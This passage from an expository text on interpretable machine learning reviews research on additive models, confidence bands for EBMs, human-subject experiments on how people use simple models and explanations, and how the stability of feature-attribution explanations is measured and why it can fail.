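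Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, show that removing the correlation between features' contributions may not be enough to tell what each feature does. In their example, the outcome depends partly on the smaller of two closely related features. A stronger penalty made the two contributions less correlated, but they still depended on each other nonlinearly. Zhang and colleagues suggest a penalty that also detects nonlinear dependence.

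The same difficulty arises when choosing a smaller set of features. Zhang and colleagues generated an outcome from features 1, 5 and 6, where feature 5 was the square of feature 3 plus a little noise. A model with the correct three features had an error of 0.528, and one that used feature 3 in place of feature 5 had an error of 0.539. On real data, where nobody knows the correct features, few people would reject the second model over a difference that small.

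### Auditing with more features or more models

Chang and colleagues recommend denser models for finding bias, because a feature with a modest effect is more likely to show up in them. This is good advice for an audit, although the race effect a dense model shows isn't necessarily the true one. The researchers acknowledge that there is no easy way to judge which GAM is closer to the causal truth. The bank could still make its lending decisions with a ten-feature model and use a denser one, trained on the same data, to check which omitted features the ten might be proxies for.

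Another response is to look at the whole Rashomon set of nearly optimal models. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives a way to do this for GAMs with step-shaped curves. The step heights of each model can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a high-dimensional space. Near the best model, the loss is roughly bowl-shaped, so the good models fill a region close to an ellipsoid. Once the algorithm has found this ellipsoid, it can search the region quickly. Where two features can substitute for each other, we expect the ellipsoid to be long and thin, because their step heights can change a lot together with little effect on the loss.

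The search finds each feature's lowest and highest importance among the good models. Zhong and colleagues examined models of diabetes data whose loss was within 1% of the best. Glucose was the most important feature in all of them, so a doctor can rely on that conclusion more than on one from a single model. Users can also request changes to a feature's curve. The blood pressure curve had a jump near 60, and when asked for a steadily falling curve, the software found an equally good model in 0.04 seconds. When a user asked to remove the jump by raising the step to its left, no good model matched the request exactly, and the closest one kept a small jump.

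Zhong and colleagues also examined a sudden dip near 330 in the curve for the lung measurement in the intensive-care data. Of 10,000 good models they sampled, 7,012 had a downward jump there, and some of the others jumped upwards. This 70% share of models is not the probability that the dip is real. They suggest that the jump varies so much because its step covers only 0.012% of the patients, or about three people if they used the same 24,508 patients as Chang and colleagues. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier explanation that the drop at 332 comes from filled-in values, which should affect many patients. The two studies may have divided the measurement into different steps, in which case the dips are not the same.

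A large set of good models is harder to understand than one, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that people would need a well-designed display to explore it. *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (2026) instead averages the predictions of all the models in the set. Averaging models A and B from the loan example would give age and credit history a coefficient of -0.025 each. This is a reasonable compromise, but the data don't favor an equal split over any other.

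### Confidence bands for EBMs

If a bank collected new data and retrained its EBM, how different would the curves be? The usual way to estimate this is bootstrapping, which means retraining the model on many random resamples of the data and measuring how much the results vary. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, show that this can badly understate the uncertainty. They generated artificial data with 1,000 cases and calculated intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time:

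| Number of features | Coverage, bootstrapped EBM | Coverage, new method | Error, EBM | Error, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29% | 95% | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 37% | 95% | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 51% | 95% | 0.58 | 1.00 |

An ordinary EBM keeps adding trees, whereas the new method from Fang and colleagues takes a running average of them. As the number of trees grows, the average settles on a result whose statistical behaviour they can calculate, which gives a confidence band around each curve. Multiplying the width of a band by √2, about 1.41, gives a range for the curve of a new model trained on an independent dataset of the same size. The range is wider because both the old and new curves contain random error.

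In this test, the new method had better coverage but predicted less accurately, and the gap grew with the number of features. On three of four real datasets, it was about as accurate as an EBM. The theory also assumes that the true relationship is additive. It applies only to numerical outcomes, so it doesn't yet cover a model that predicts whether a loan defaults.

Concurvity also limits when these bands can be used. The fastest version of the method assumes that the features' effects barely overlap. Another version makes a weaker assumption that still rules out nearly interchangeable features. In the loan example, age and credit history are completely interchangeable, so neither version would apply. The bank would first need data on applicants who opened their first account at a different age.

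## Experiments on whether simple models help people

A bank's loan officers may decide no better with a short additive model than with a black box, even if the bank knows how far to trust the model's curves. Only experiments with people can show whether the simple model helps, and the answer depends on what the experiments measure. *Simulatability* is how well a person can predict the model's output. *Decision quality* is how good the person's own decisions are with the model's help, which includes overruling the model when it is wrong. *Preference* is which model or explanation people like, trust or find easiest. A loan officer could predict every score correctly and still approve bad loans, or prefer a chart that they misread.

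### Pricing apartments with two or eight features

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They preregistered their hypotheses, recording them before collecting the data.

Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with help from a linear regression model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as floor area, number of bathrooms and distance from the subway. The model used either all eight features or only floor area and number of bathrooms. Participants saw either the model's coefficients or a black box, which made four groups. In the first two experiments, a fifth group estimated prices without a model.

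The two models had the same constant and the same coefficients for bathrooms and floor area, and both explained 82% of the variance in prices. The researchers also chose apartments for which the models' rounded predictions agreed, with one exception near the end. So any difference in people's behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

After ten practice apartments, each participant in the first experiment guessed what the model would predict for twelve more, seeing the model's prediction for each one and then giving their own estimate of the price. The first guess measures simulatability. The final estimate shows how closely the participant followed the model. Following it was usually wise, because the model was more accurate than the participants on ordinary apartments.

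The last apartment was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was $700,000 higher than it would be for the same apartment with one bathroom. A sensible user would estimate a price well below the model's prediction.

In the table, t and F measure the difference between groups relative to the random variation in the data, and p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the presentation had no effect.

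| Experiment | People | Guessing the prediction: two visible coefficients against all other versions | Following the model: two visible coefficients against eight hidden ones | Correcting the three-bathroom apartment: visible against hidden coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New York prices | 1,250 | Better, t(994) = -12.06, p < 0.001 | No clear difference, t(994) = 0.67, p = 0.5 | Worse, F(1, 994) = 8.81, p = 0.003 |
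| 2. Prices divided by ten | 750 | Better, t(594) = -10.41, p < 0.001 | No clear difference, t(594) = 0.49, p = 0.626 | Worse, t(594) = -4.16, p < 0.001 |
| 3. Own estimate first | 1,000 | | No clear difference, t(798) = -0.87, p = 0.384 | No clear difference, t(798) = -0.19, p = 0.847 |
| 4. No warning | 397 | | | Worse, t(393) = -3.65, p < 0.001 |
| 4. With a warning | 403 | | | No clear difference, t(401) = -0.004, p = 0.996 |

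Seeing two coefficients made the model much easier to simulate. The test statistics imply an improvement of about one standard deviation of participants' average errors in both experiments. Participants who saw eight coefficients guessed the predictions worse than any other group. This supports using few features, since showing the coefficients helped only when there were two.

Helping people simulate the model better did not help them use it better. They followed the clear two-feature model no more closely than the eight-feature black box, although the first experiment was large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference. Having any model considerably improved people's estimates for ordinary apartments (t(1245) = 15.28, p < 0.001), but they would have done even better by copying its predictions.

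Participants' stated confidence in a model was also a poor guide to how closely they followed it. In the first experiment, they were more confident in the predictions of the clear two-feature model than in those of the eight-feature black box, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but they deviated from both models' predictions by the same amount. The difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment.

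On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the coefficients stayed closer to the inflated prediction. This harm was roughly 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second, much smaller than the gain in simulatability. The other unusual apartment was a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and the two models predicted different prices for it. Seeing the coefficients again made people's price estimates less accurate (F(1, 994) = 31.98, p < 0.001), and the group with no model was the most accurate.

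### Why visible coefficients made errors harder to catch

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had two explanations. One was overload, since a screen full of numbers may distract people from the apartment itself. The other was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one already has in mind. In the first two experiments, people could see their own guess of the model's prediction when they gave their final estimate. Those who saw the coefficients could work out that the prediction would be high. Those with a black box wrongly assumed that the model would account for the odd layout, so they guessed lower, and that guess may have lowered their final estimate.

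The third experiment changed the order. Participants estimated all twelve prices before they heard about any model, and then revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. This made it possible to calculate the *weight of advice*:

|final estimate - first estimate| / |model's prediction - first estimate|

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and moves to $1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. The weight did not differ significantly between the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box (t(819) = 1.27, p = 0.205). Calling the black box a "human expert" made no clear difference. Showing the coefficients no longer did detectable harm on the unusual apartments, perhaps because people had already looked carefully at each apartment to make their own estimate.

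In the fourth experiment, participants did not guess the model's prediction, so they could not anchor on that guess. All of them used the two-feature model, and half saw a red message whenever an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The two such apartments were the earlier one and a stranger one with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. For the second, the model adds $350,000 for floor area and $1.05 million for bathrooms.

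Without the message, participants who saw the coefficients again made smaller corrections on both apartments, so anchoring on an earlier guess can't be the whole explanation. With the message, the difference disappeared for the first apartment and was no longer significant for the second (t(394) = -1.64, p = 0.101), though a smaller effect may remain there.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues interpret this as evidence of overload. That may be right, but two coefficients are not much to take in. The coefficients may instead have made the high price look justified, because people could see that three bathrooms at $350,000 each add up to more than a million. The message also asked people to consider the odd layout, which comes close to telling them to adjust their estimate. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

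A bank could act on the result without knowing which explanation of it is correct. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest warning users about unusual cases, asking for their own judgement first, and hiding the coefficients until someone requests them.

The researchers themselves found the coefficients very useful. They designed the three-bathroom apartment after seeing from the coefficients that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, which would have been harder to notice with a black box. So the coefficients helped people who were studying the model but hindered people who were using it to price an apartment. Similarly, Caruana and colleagues found the suspicious terms in the pneumonia model while reviewing the whole model, not while treating a patient. Both examples support examining a simple model before deployment more than they support displaying its coefficients beside every decision.

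### Lay participants and short tasks

Because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, the apartment experiments show that displaying coefficients can cause people to miss an error. Transparency therefore doesn't always help users catch mistakes. But we can't tell from these experiments how large the effect would be for a loan officer who has used the same model for a year. The participants saw at most 22 apartments, so they had little chance to learn the model's weaknesses, and their flat payment of between $1.00 and $2.50 gave them no financial reason to try.

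With more experience, people may also learn something about the task from a simple model, a benefit that a short study would mostly miss. In a pilot for the third experiment, people who used the clear two-feature model began to give first estimates close to its predictions before seeing those predictions (t(239) = -3.42, p < 0.001). They had probably learned the coefficients and were using them to price apartments on their own.

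Expertise doesn't guarantee better results, though. Most of the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study missed data problems that were visible in their plots.

Some details of the apartment task may have put particular models at a disadvantage. People with the two-feature model could see six facts that it ignored, and might have considered it too crude. The eight-feature model gave the total number of rooms a negative coefficient, which might have looked like a mistake. The experiments also didn't test whether simplicity helps people to audit a model, contest a decision or persuade a legal department. People priced ordinary apartments about as well with the clear two-feature model as with either black box, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a simple model for those reasons.

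### Misreading log-odds

A coefficient of $350,000 per bathroom means that each extra bathroom adds $350,000 to the predicted price. The coefficients of a logistic regression are harder to read because they are in log-odds. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a feature with a coefficient of 1.61. Raising this feature by one unit multiplies anyone's odds by e^1.61, or about 5.

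Suppose Alice's risk is 0.10 and Bob's is 0.25, and both raise the feature by one unit. Suppose also that the model's owner treats a risk of 0.5 or more as high.

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Risk before | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Odds before | 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.111 | 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.333 |
| Odds after multiplying by 5 | 0.556 | 1.667 |
| Risk after | 0.556 / 1.556 = 0.36 | 1.667 / 2.667 = 0.63 |
| Change in risk | +0.26 | +0.38 |

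The same coefficient, 1.61, raises Alice's risk by 26 percentage points and Bob's by 38, and only Bob becomes high-risk. Neither could easily see this from the coefficient alone.

#### A straight-line alternative

Dervovic and colleagues propose replacing the S-shaped curve that turns log-odds into probabilities with three straight pieces:

probability = 0.5 + score / 5.2, with anything below 0 set to 0 and anything above 1 set to 1

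They prove that no other function made of three straight pieces approximates a logistic regression with a smaller squared error. The 5.2 is rounded from a constant of about 5.199. The method works on a finished model without retraining. Dividing each coefficient by 5.2 gives its effect in probability, so a coefficient of 1.61 adds 0.31 to everyone's probability, until the total reaches 0 or 1. In the linearised model, Alice's risk rises from 0.08 to 0.39 and Bob's from 0.29 to 0.60. These figures are slightly off, but Bob is still the only one who becomes high-risk.

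Linearising the earlier loan model works well for the applicant with a score of -0.8. A third missed payment raises the linearised risk from 0.35 to 0.48, close to the original rise from 0.31 to 0.48. It works poorly for an applicant with a score of -4, whose original risk doubles from 0.02 to 0.04 while the linearised risk stays at 0. In general, the method turns every probability below about 0.07 into 0 and every probability above about 0.93 into 1.

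On public credit and bankruptcy data, linearising three kinds of model lowered the AUC by no more than 0.003 on average. But for two of the three, about 80% of the predictions on Lending Club loans became exactly 0 or 1. A lender that sets interest rates according to small differences in risk couldn't use those predictions.

#### Testing it on AI practitioners

The researchers, who worked at JPMorgan, then tested both kinds of model on AI researchers and practitioners there. They invited 101 people and analysed the answers of 36. In each of six scenarios, a participant saw the three coefficients of a logistic regression with two features, the coefficients of its linearised version, and the output of both models for one input. One feature then changed, and the participant had to say whether each output would rise or fall, and by roughly how much.

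People predicted the direction of the change somewhat better with the linearised model than with the logistic model. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in correct answers was 3 to 16 percentage points. They predicted the size of the change much better, with an interval of 23 to 50 points, and the most common answer for the logistic model was "don't know". Yet most participants said that neither model was easier to use, while thirteen chose the linearised model and one chose the logistic model. Many people therefore did much better with one model without noticing that it was easier, which is a good reason not to measure understanding by preference.

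The study does not show how well an expert can read a logistic regression labelled as one. Nobody told the participants what kinds of model they were looking at, so they had to work out what the coefficients meant from a few training examples. Someone who knew that the coefficients were log-odds could have calculated the answers. The result applies more directly to people who receive a list of coefficients with little explanation, as a customer might. Even with so little explanation, the participants could usually tell the direction of an effect from its sign.

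### Curves, heat maps and rules

GAMs add another difficulty, because the reader has to understand a curve for each feature instead of a single number. Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, found that sparse linear models imposed the lowest *cognitive load*, or mental effort, but were the least accurate, while GAMs were more accurate but harder to read. Their compromise, COGAM, shows some features as linear factors and draws simpler curves for others. To choose between versions, it counts the visual chunks a reader has to take in. The researchers checked this count against how long people took to read the charts.

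They then tested COGAM on users against both alternatives. NUS Computing's *Human-centred explainable AI*, an article from the researchers' university, reports that the study measured how well people remembered the explanations, how well they applied them to new cases, and how much effort they needed. It also reports that COGAM reduced cognitive load. These measures make the study more informative than a survey of opinions. The apartment experiments are still a reason for caution, because a model that was much easier to simulate didn't improve people's decisions.

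Counting features doesn't measure how complex a GAM's curves are. Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, studied how properties of the curves, such as the number of kinks (local peaks and dips), affect how much effort they take to read. A GAM with five nearly straight curves may be easier to read than one with three jagged curves.

Pair terms appear as heat maps instead of curves. *Interpretability-by-Design* compared the plots of a GAM with pair terms, which were a curve and heat maps, with its own CALM plots, which give a feature several curves and a rule for choosing between them. Twenty-five participants answered questions about how the hour of the day affects predicted bike rentals. They got 54% right with the CALM plots and 34% with the GAM's plots. The 13 participants who described themselves as advanced or expert in machine learning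 got 65% and 31% right.

These percentages come from only two questions per model, with 27 of 50 answers correct for CALM and 17 of 50 for the heat maps. Most of the difference came from a question about how long it takes for the prediction to fall by 50 rentals, which 40% answered correctly with CALM and 12% with the heat maps. On the other question, 68% were correct with CALM and 56% with the heat maps. Everyone used CALM first, after a warm-up on an artificial model, and saw the heat maps only on the bike data. Tiredness could have hurt the heat maps' scores, while familiarity with the data could have helped them. *Interpretability-by-Design* acknowledges that the order was not balanced. The result is encouraging for CALM, but a larger study that varied the order could easily find a different gap.

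#### Weights or rules

A decision tree is also a simple model, and it requires no adding up. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) compared decision trees with linear models, using 340 participants and 27,600 trials. They trained neural networks on six features of wines and mushrooms, and explained each network with the weights of a linear model, the rules of a decision tree, or a mixture of the two. Participants had to predict the network's output, or change one feature so that the output would switch.

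Weights helped most with the wines, where the features had roughly linear effects, and rules helped most with the mushrooms, where the effects weren't linear, so the best choice depends on the data. Participants predicted outputs less accurately when they had to remember the rules than when they could read them, but having to remember the weights didn't reduce their accuracy. This matters if people will use a model from memory, as a doctor might at a bedside.

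People were worse at finding a change that would switch the output than at predicting the output. An applicant who has been refused a loan faces the harder task, because they want to know what would get it approved. A study that tests only whether people can predict a model's output may therefore overestimate how much an explanation helps them. The weights and rules in this study only approximated a neural network, so the results are better evidence about how to present an explanation than about whether to replace a complex model with a simple one.

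### When people prefer more

People sometimes prefer longer explanations to shorter ones. In *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021) asked participants to choose between explanations with three features and explanations with six. The explanations also differed in format and level of detail, and a statistical model separated the effects. In the first study, 216 people judged explanations of targeted advertisements and refused loans, and preferred six features in both cases. Under the usual model for such choices, the estimates imply that if the explanations were otherwise the same, an average participant would pick the longer one about 66% of the time for advertisements and 72% for loans.

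In the second study, 960 people judged explanations of a lender's decision to approve or refuse a large or small loan. They preferred explanations with six features in all four situations except the refusal of a small loan, where the difference was not significant.

These results don't contradict the CFPB's view that more than four reasons are unlikely to help a refused applicant. The participants chose for a fictional consumer, and nobody tested whether they understood the longer explanation or could act on it. People may like six reasons because a longer list looks more thorough.

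Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, collected about 3,000 judgments from 390 people on rules of the form "if these conditions hold, predict this". The rules covered four subject areas. People showed no preference for shorter rules in any area, and in two they preferred longer ones.

Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish between a *comprehensible* model, which people can apply to new cases with few mistakes, and a *plausible* one, which they accept as an explanation. The rule that tomorrow will be about as warm as today is comprehensible, but few people would accept it as an explanation of the weather. The researchers relate the preference for longer rules to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a detailed description to be more probable than a vaguer one that includes it. An extra condition can make a rule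 more convincing even when it doesn't improve the prediction. If so, a lender that chose the explanations people liked best might end up with longer ones that are no more informative.

*Clarity* (Panousis and Marcos, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Ramaswamy and others in which users preferred explanations with only a handful of concepts. *Incremental XAI* (2024) reports that people consider simpler explanations more probable, but that oversimplified ones erode trust. These findings would fit a preference for explanations that give a moderate number of reasons, but the studies used different materials and none establishes a best number.

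Layout may also matter. In *Unpacking Interpretability*, Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues (2026) asked 73 people which of two equally good ways of packing items into bins was easier to understand. How neatly the display was ordered was one of the strongest influences on their answers. Packing is a different task from prediction, but a lender can easily sort a list of reasons.

### Trust in models built from concepts

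Additive models can also explain image classification if their features are things people can name. A *concept bottleneck model* first estimates whether an image shows concepts such as "black wings" or "red bill", then adds up their weighted scores to choose a species. Sparse versions use only a few concepts for each image, which keeps the explanation short. The explanation can still be false, because the model may score "red bill" highly for a bird whose bill is grey.

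In an example from Panousis and Marcos, two models identify birds using 312 possible concepts, and the more accurate model gives a much worse description of the bird. The first model is right about 77% of the time and uses about 11 concepts per image, of which 54% are present. The second is right about 83% of the time but uses about 51 concepts per image, of which only 15% are present.

They then showed 50 participants the concepts that various models had used for 30 images, with the contribution of each concept. Participants rated how likely it was that the model had classified the image correctly, and Panousis and Marcos took a model's average rating as a measure of trust. They compared this with several properties of the models:

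| Property of the model | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|
| Share of its concepts that are present in the image | 0.94 |
| Share of available concepts it leaves out | 0.63 |
| Accuracy | -0.47 |
| Clarity, a combined measure of all three | 0.97 |

The single-property correlations for leaving out concepts and for accuracy are not statistically significant. The reported p-values imply that the study compared only eight models, too few to establish how much sparsity matters by itself, especially since the sparser models also tended to use more correct concepts. People trusted models mainly when the listed concepts matched the image, so a short list of wrong concepts probably wouldn't have convinced them.

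These trust ratings measure something closer to preference than to decision quality. The most trusted models were not the most accurate, and an average rating doesn't show whether people trusted the correct predictions. To find out, Panousis and Marcos would have to compare each rating with whether the model classified that image correctly.

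## Why explanations of complex models can change abruptly

Two loan applicants can have almost the same details and exactly the same score but receive very different explanations, and both explanations can be correct. An attribution often describes how much the score would change if each feature changed, and this sensitivity can differ sharply between similar inputs even when their scores are almost the same. Additive models limit this problem but don't always prevent it.

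### Measures of stability

Write g(x) for the explanation of an input x, a list with one number per feature. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measure its stability with the *local Lipschitz estimate*, the largest value of

‖g(x′) - g(x)‖ / ‖x′ - x‖

for any input x′ within a chosen distance of x. The double bars stand for straight-line length, the square root of the sum of squares. An estimate of 5 means that changing the input by 0.01 changes the explanation by at most 0.05. The measure is local because there is no reason to expect applicants with very different finances to have similar explanations. Software has to search for the largest ratio by trying many inputs, so the estimate it reports may be too low.

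A second version compares x only with nearby examples in a dataset. This is easy to calculate, and it suits features such as home ownership, which can't change by a small amount. But it is a weaker test, because it misses instability between the examples.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no value of the estimate is ideal, and they use it only to compare methods. Even these comparisons require the units to stay the same. Measuring income in pounds instead of thousands of pounds changes the distances and the gradients, and therefore the estimate, even though the model is the same.

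*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) defines *maximum sensitivity* as the largest change in the explanation within a radius r of the input, without dividing by the distance between the inputs. Random sampling can approximate this value well, and it is at most r times the local Lipschitz estimate. Bhatt and colleagues use both the maximum and the average change, and count only neighbours for which the model gives the same output. This restriction is sensible because a different output may deserve a different explanation.

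*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) lists three other measures of stability, which compare the relative change in an explanation with the change in the input, the network's internal representation and its raw outputs, respectively. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) compares feature rankings before and after a change, and counts how many of the top features stay at the top. A bank that reports only the main reasons for a refusal might care most about this count.

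All of these measures can reward an uninformative explanation. Yeh and colleagues point out that an explanation that never changes has the lowest possible sensitivity, so a bank could score perfectly by giving every applicant the same reasons. (Whether stability is desirable is a question for a later section.)

### A small change that reverses the explanation

Suppose a lender reacts only to the worse of two warning signs, x1 and x2:

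f(x1, x2) = max(10x1, 10x2)

At (0.50, 0.51), the score is 5.1 and only x2 affects it, so the gradient is (0, 10). At (0.51, 0.50), the score is also 5.1, but only x1 affects it, so the gradient is (10, 0). The distance between the two inputs is √0.0002, or about 0.0141, and the distance between their explanations is √200, or about 14.1, which is 1,000 times as large. For the closer pair (0.5000, 0.5001) and (0.5001, 0.5000), the ratio is 100,000, and it grows without limit as such pairs get closer.

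The table shows the measures for the gradient at (0.50, 0.51). The average weights all points in the circle equally, including those with other scores.

| Radius | Local Lipschitz estimate | Maximum sensitivity | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 2,000 | 14.1 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 2,000 | 14.1 | 6.4 |

The gradient changes at the line x1 = x2, about 0.007 away. The smallest circle doesn't reach this line, so the explanation looks perfectly stable within it. The larger circles include points just across the line, where the ratio is almost 14.1 / 0.007, or about 2,000. A stability figure therefore means little without the radius.

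The explanation method also matters. *Integrated gradients* averages the gradient along a straight path from a reference input to the actual one, then multiplies each feature's average by the distance it has moved. *SmoothGrad* averages the gradient over many copies of the input with random noise added. For the original pair of inputs, the methods give:

| | At (0.50, 0.51) | At (0.51, 0.50) | Ratio |
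|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 10) | (10, 0) | 1,000 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | (0, 5.1) | (5.1, 0) | 510 |
| SmoothGrad, noise of 0.1 | (4.72, 5.28) | (5.28, 4.72) | 56 |
| SHAP, missing features set to 0 | (2.5, 2.6) | (2.6, 2.5) | 10 |

The ratios aren't strictly comparable, because gradients are slopes and SHAP values are shares of the score. But the first two methods move all the credit from one feature to the other, while SHAP hardly changes. At the first input, x1 gets a credit of 5.0 if it is revealed before x2 and 0 if it is revealed after. SHAP averages the two, so its values depend little on which feature is slightly larger.

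The gradient is correct at both inputs. Ghorbani and colleagues make the same point about saliency maps, which accurately show how sensitive a network is at each image. Two maps differ greatly because the network's sensitivity differs between the two images.

### Curvature

For a smooth model, Ghorbani and colleagues use a simple approximation:

change in gradient ≈ H × change in input

H is the *Hessian*, the matrix of the model's second derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the gradient for feature i changes as feature j changes. In a linear model, every entry is zero, so the gradient never changes. In the earlier loan example, the interaction term 0.5 × missed payments × debt share makes the entry for those two features 0.5, so raising the debt share by 0.1 raises the gradient for missed payments by 0.05.

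This approximation breaks down at a sharp corner. The lender's max function is linear on both sides of the line x1 = x2, so its second derivatives are zero there and the formula predicts no change, even between two inputs whose gradients are completely different. Many neural networks have the same problem because they use *ReLU* units, which replace negative numbers with zero. These networks are made up of a huge number of linear pieces that meet at corners. Ghorbani and colleagues had to replace the ReLU units with a smooth approximation while searching for small input changes that would disrupt an explanation. The changes they found also disrupted explanations of the original networks.

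### Why additive scores are more stable

The Hessian shows how additivity and stability are connected. The results below aren't in Ghorbani and colleagues' paper, but they follow from the definitions.

In an additive score, each term depends on one feature, so every off-diagonal entry of the Hessian is zero. Changing one feature therefore can't alter any other feature's contribution or its entry in the gradient. When only one feature changes, its contribution changes by exactly as much as the score, so the explanation can't change abruptly unless the score does. For example, when an applicant's income rises from 40 to 41 thousand in the original loan model, the score and the contribution of income both fall by 0.02, and the other contributions stay the same. In the max example, by contrast, moving x1 alone from 0.50 to 0.52 changes the score by only 0.1 but reverses the gradient.

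When several features change together, the limit depends on the steepest shape function. If no shape function has a slope of more than K, each contribution changes by at most K times the change in its own feature. The local Lipschitz estimate for the contributions is then at most K, however many features there are. For the loan model, the estimate is 1.2, the coefficient of debt share. The same limit applies to SHAP with marginal averages, because it only subtracts a constant from each contribution.

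These results hold only on the scale where the contributions add up. In the loan example, the gradient for debt share is always 1.2 in log-odds. In probability, it rises from about 0.26 to 0.30 when the original applicant misses a third payment, although the debt hasn't changed. Explaining the probability instead of the log-odds therefore loses some of the stability of an additive model.

A GAM's gradient can also change quickly where one of its curves bends sharply. The curvature penalty used to fit smooth GAMs limits this. Between two values a and a′ of a feature, the slope of its curve changes by at most

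√(|a′ - a| × ∫ f″(t)² dt)

The penalty keeps the integral small. People usually add the penalty to prevent overfitting, but it also makes gradient explanations more stable.

### Why the number of features matters

Ghorbani and colleagues also explain why explanations of models with many inputs can be especially fragile. Consider a weighted sum passed through a curve q, as in logistic regression, where q turns log-odds into a probability:

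f(x) = q(w1x1 + w2x2 + ... + wdxd)

The gradient for feature i is its weight times the slope of q. If the features change by small amounts δ1 to δd, every entry of the gradient changes by the same proportion, approximately

(w1δ1 + w2δ2 + ... + wdδd) × q″/q′

Suppose each feature can move by at most ε. The sum is largest in absolute value when every feature moves by ε in the direction that makes its term positive, or when they all move by ε the opposite way. Its absolute value is then ε times the total of the absolute weights.

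Ghorbani and colleagues assume that the squares of the weights add up to a fixed number, because training methods often limit the overall size of the weights. If that number is 1 and the model uses k features, the absolute weights add up to at most √k, by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. They reach √k when all the weights are the same size.

| | Features used | Largest total of absolute weights |
|---|---|---|
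| Small scoring model | 9 | 3 |
| Colour image, 224 by 224 pixels | 150,528 | 388 |

This is a mathematical reason to expect sparse models to have more stable explanations, but it depends on what counts as a small change. If the limit applies to the straight-line length of the whole change instead of to each feature, the worst-case sum is ε for both models. The sum is also typically about ε if each feature randomly moves up or down by ε. Having many features therefore mainly helps someone who can deliberately adjust all of them. The comparison also assumes that both models' weights have the same overall size. A nine-feature model with large weights can have a larger worst-case sum than a model with a thousand tiny ones.

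*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) analyses the same kind of model using straight-line distance. It finds that the stability of the gradient depends on the curvature of q and the overall length of the weights. The stability of integrated gradients also depends on the distance from the reference input.

This simple model can't produce the reversal in the max example. All the entries of its gradient change by the same proportion, so a feature with twice the gradient of another keeps twice its gradient. Ghorbani and colleagues divide each saliency map by its total before comparing maps, which would remove the change entirely. If the weighted sum stays the same, the gradient does too, so the explanation can't change while the score stays the same. Ghorbani and colleagues show that it can in a network with two layers, because the input change that most disrupts the explanation can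 point in a different direction from the one that most disrupts the prediction. This lets an attacker alter the explanation and leave the prediction almost unchanged.

### Jumps in additive models

The stability of additive contributions depends on the shape functions having limited slopes, but an EBM's curves are step-shaped. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) notes that the pair terms are step functions too. At the edge of a step, an arbitrarily small change in the feature can change its contribution by a fixed amount. In the earlier example, the income curve drops by 1.0 at 40 thousand. The ratio of the change in contribution to the change in income (in thousands) is 5 for applicants earning 39.9 and 40.1 thousand, and 500 for those earning 39.999 and 40.001 thousand.

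*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* reports a jump of this kind in an EBM, where the contribution of blood oxygen drops at a value of 332 because missing measurements were filled in with that value. A patient with a measured value of 332 gets the same low contribution as patients without a measurement, while a patient with a slightly lower value gets a much higher one, so the predicted risk jumps too.

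Jumps can also cancel out in the score. Suppose the income curve drops by 1.0 at 40 thousand, the debt curve rises by 1.0 at a debt share of 0.40, and both are flat nearby:

| | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 39.9 | 40.1 |
| Debt share | 0.399 | 0.401 |
| Contribution of income | 0 | -1.0 |
| Contribution of debt | 0 | +1.0 |
| Total | 0 | 0 |

The applicants are nearly identical and have the same score, but debt counts heavily against only one of them. So even an additive model can give similar people different explanations for the same result. Contributions from smooth curves can also cancel out, but they change gradually.

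Using the gradient as the explanation would hide these jumps. An EBM's curves are flat within each interval, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, and its local Lipschitz estimate is zero unless the search happens to include a jump. The explanation would be very stable but would give an applicant no information.

The explanation method can itself cause abrupt changes, however smooth the model is. For data in tables, LIME can divide each feature into intervals before fitting its linear model. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2024) points out that two inputs in the same intervals then get the same explanation, while two inputs on either side of a boundary may get completely different ones.

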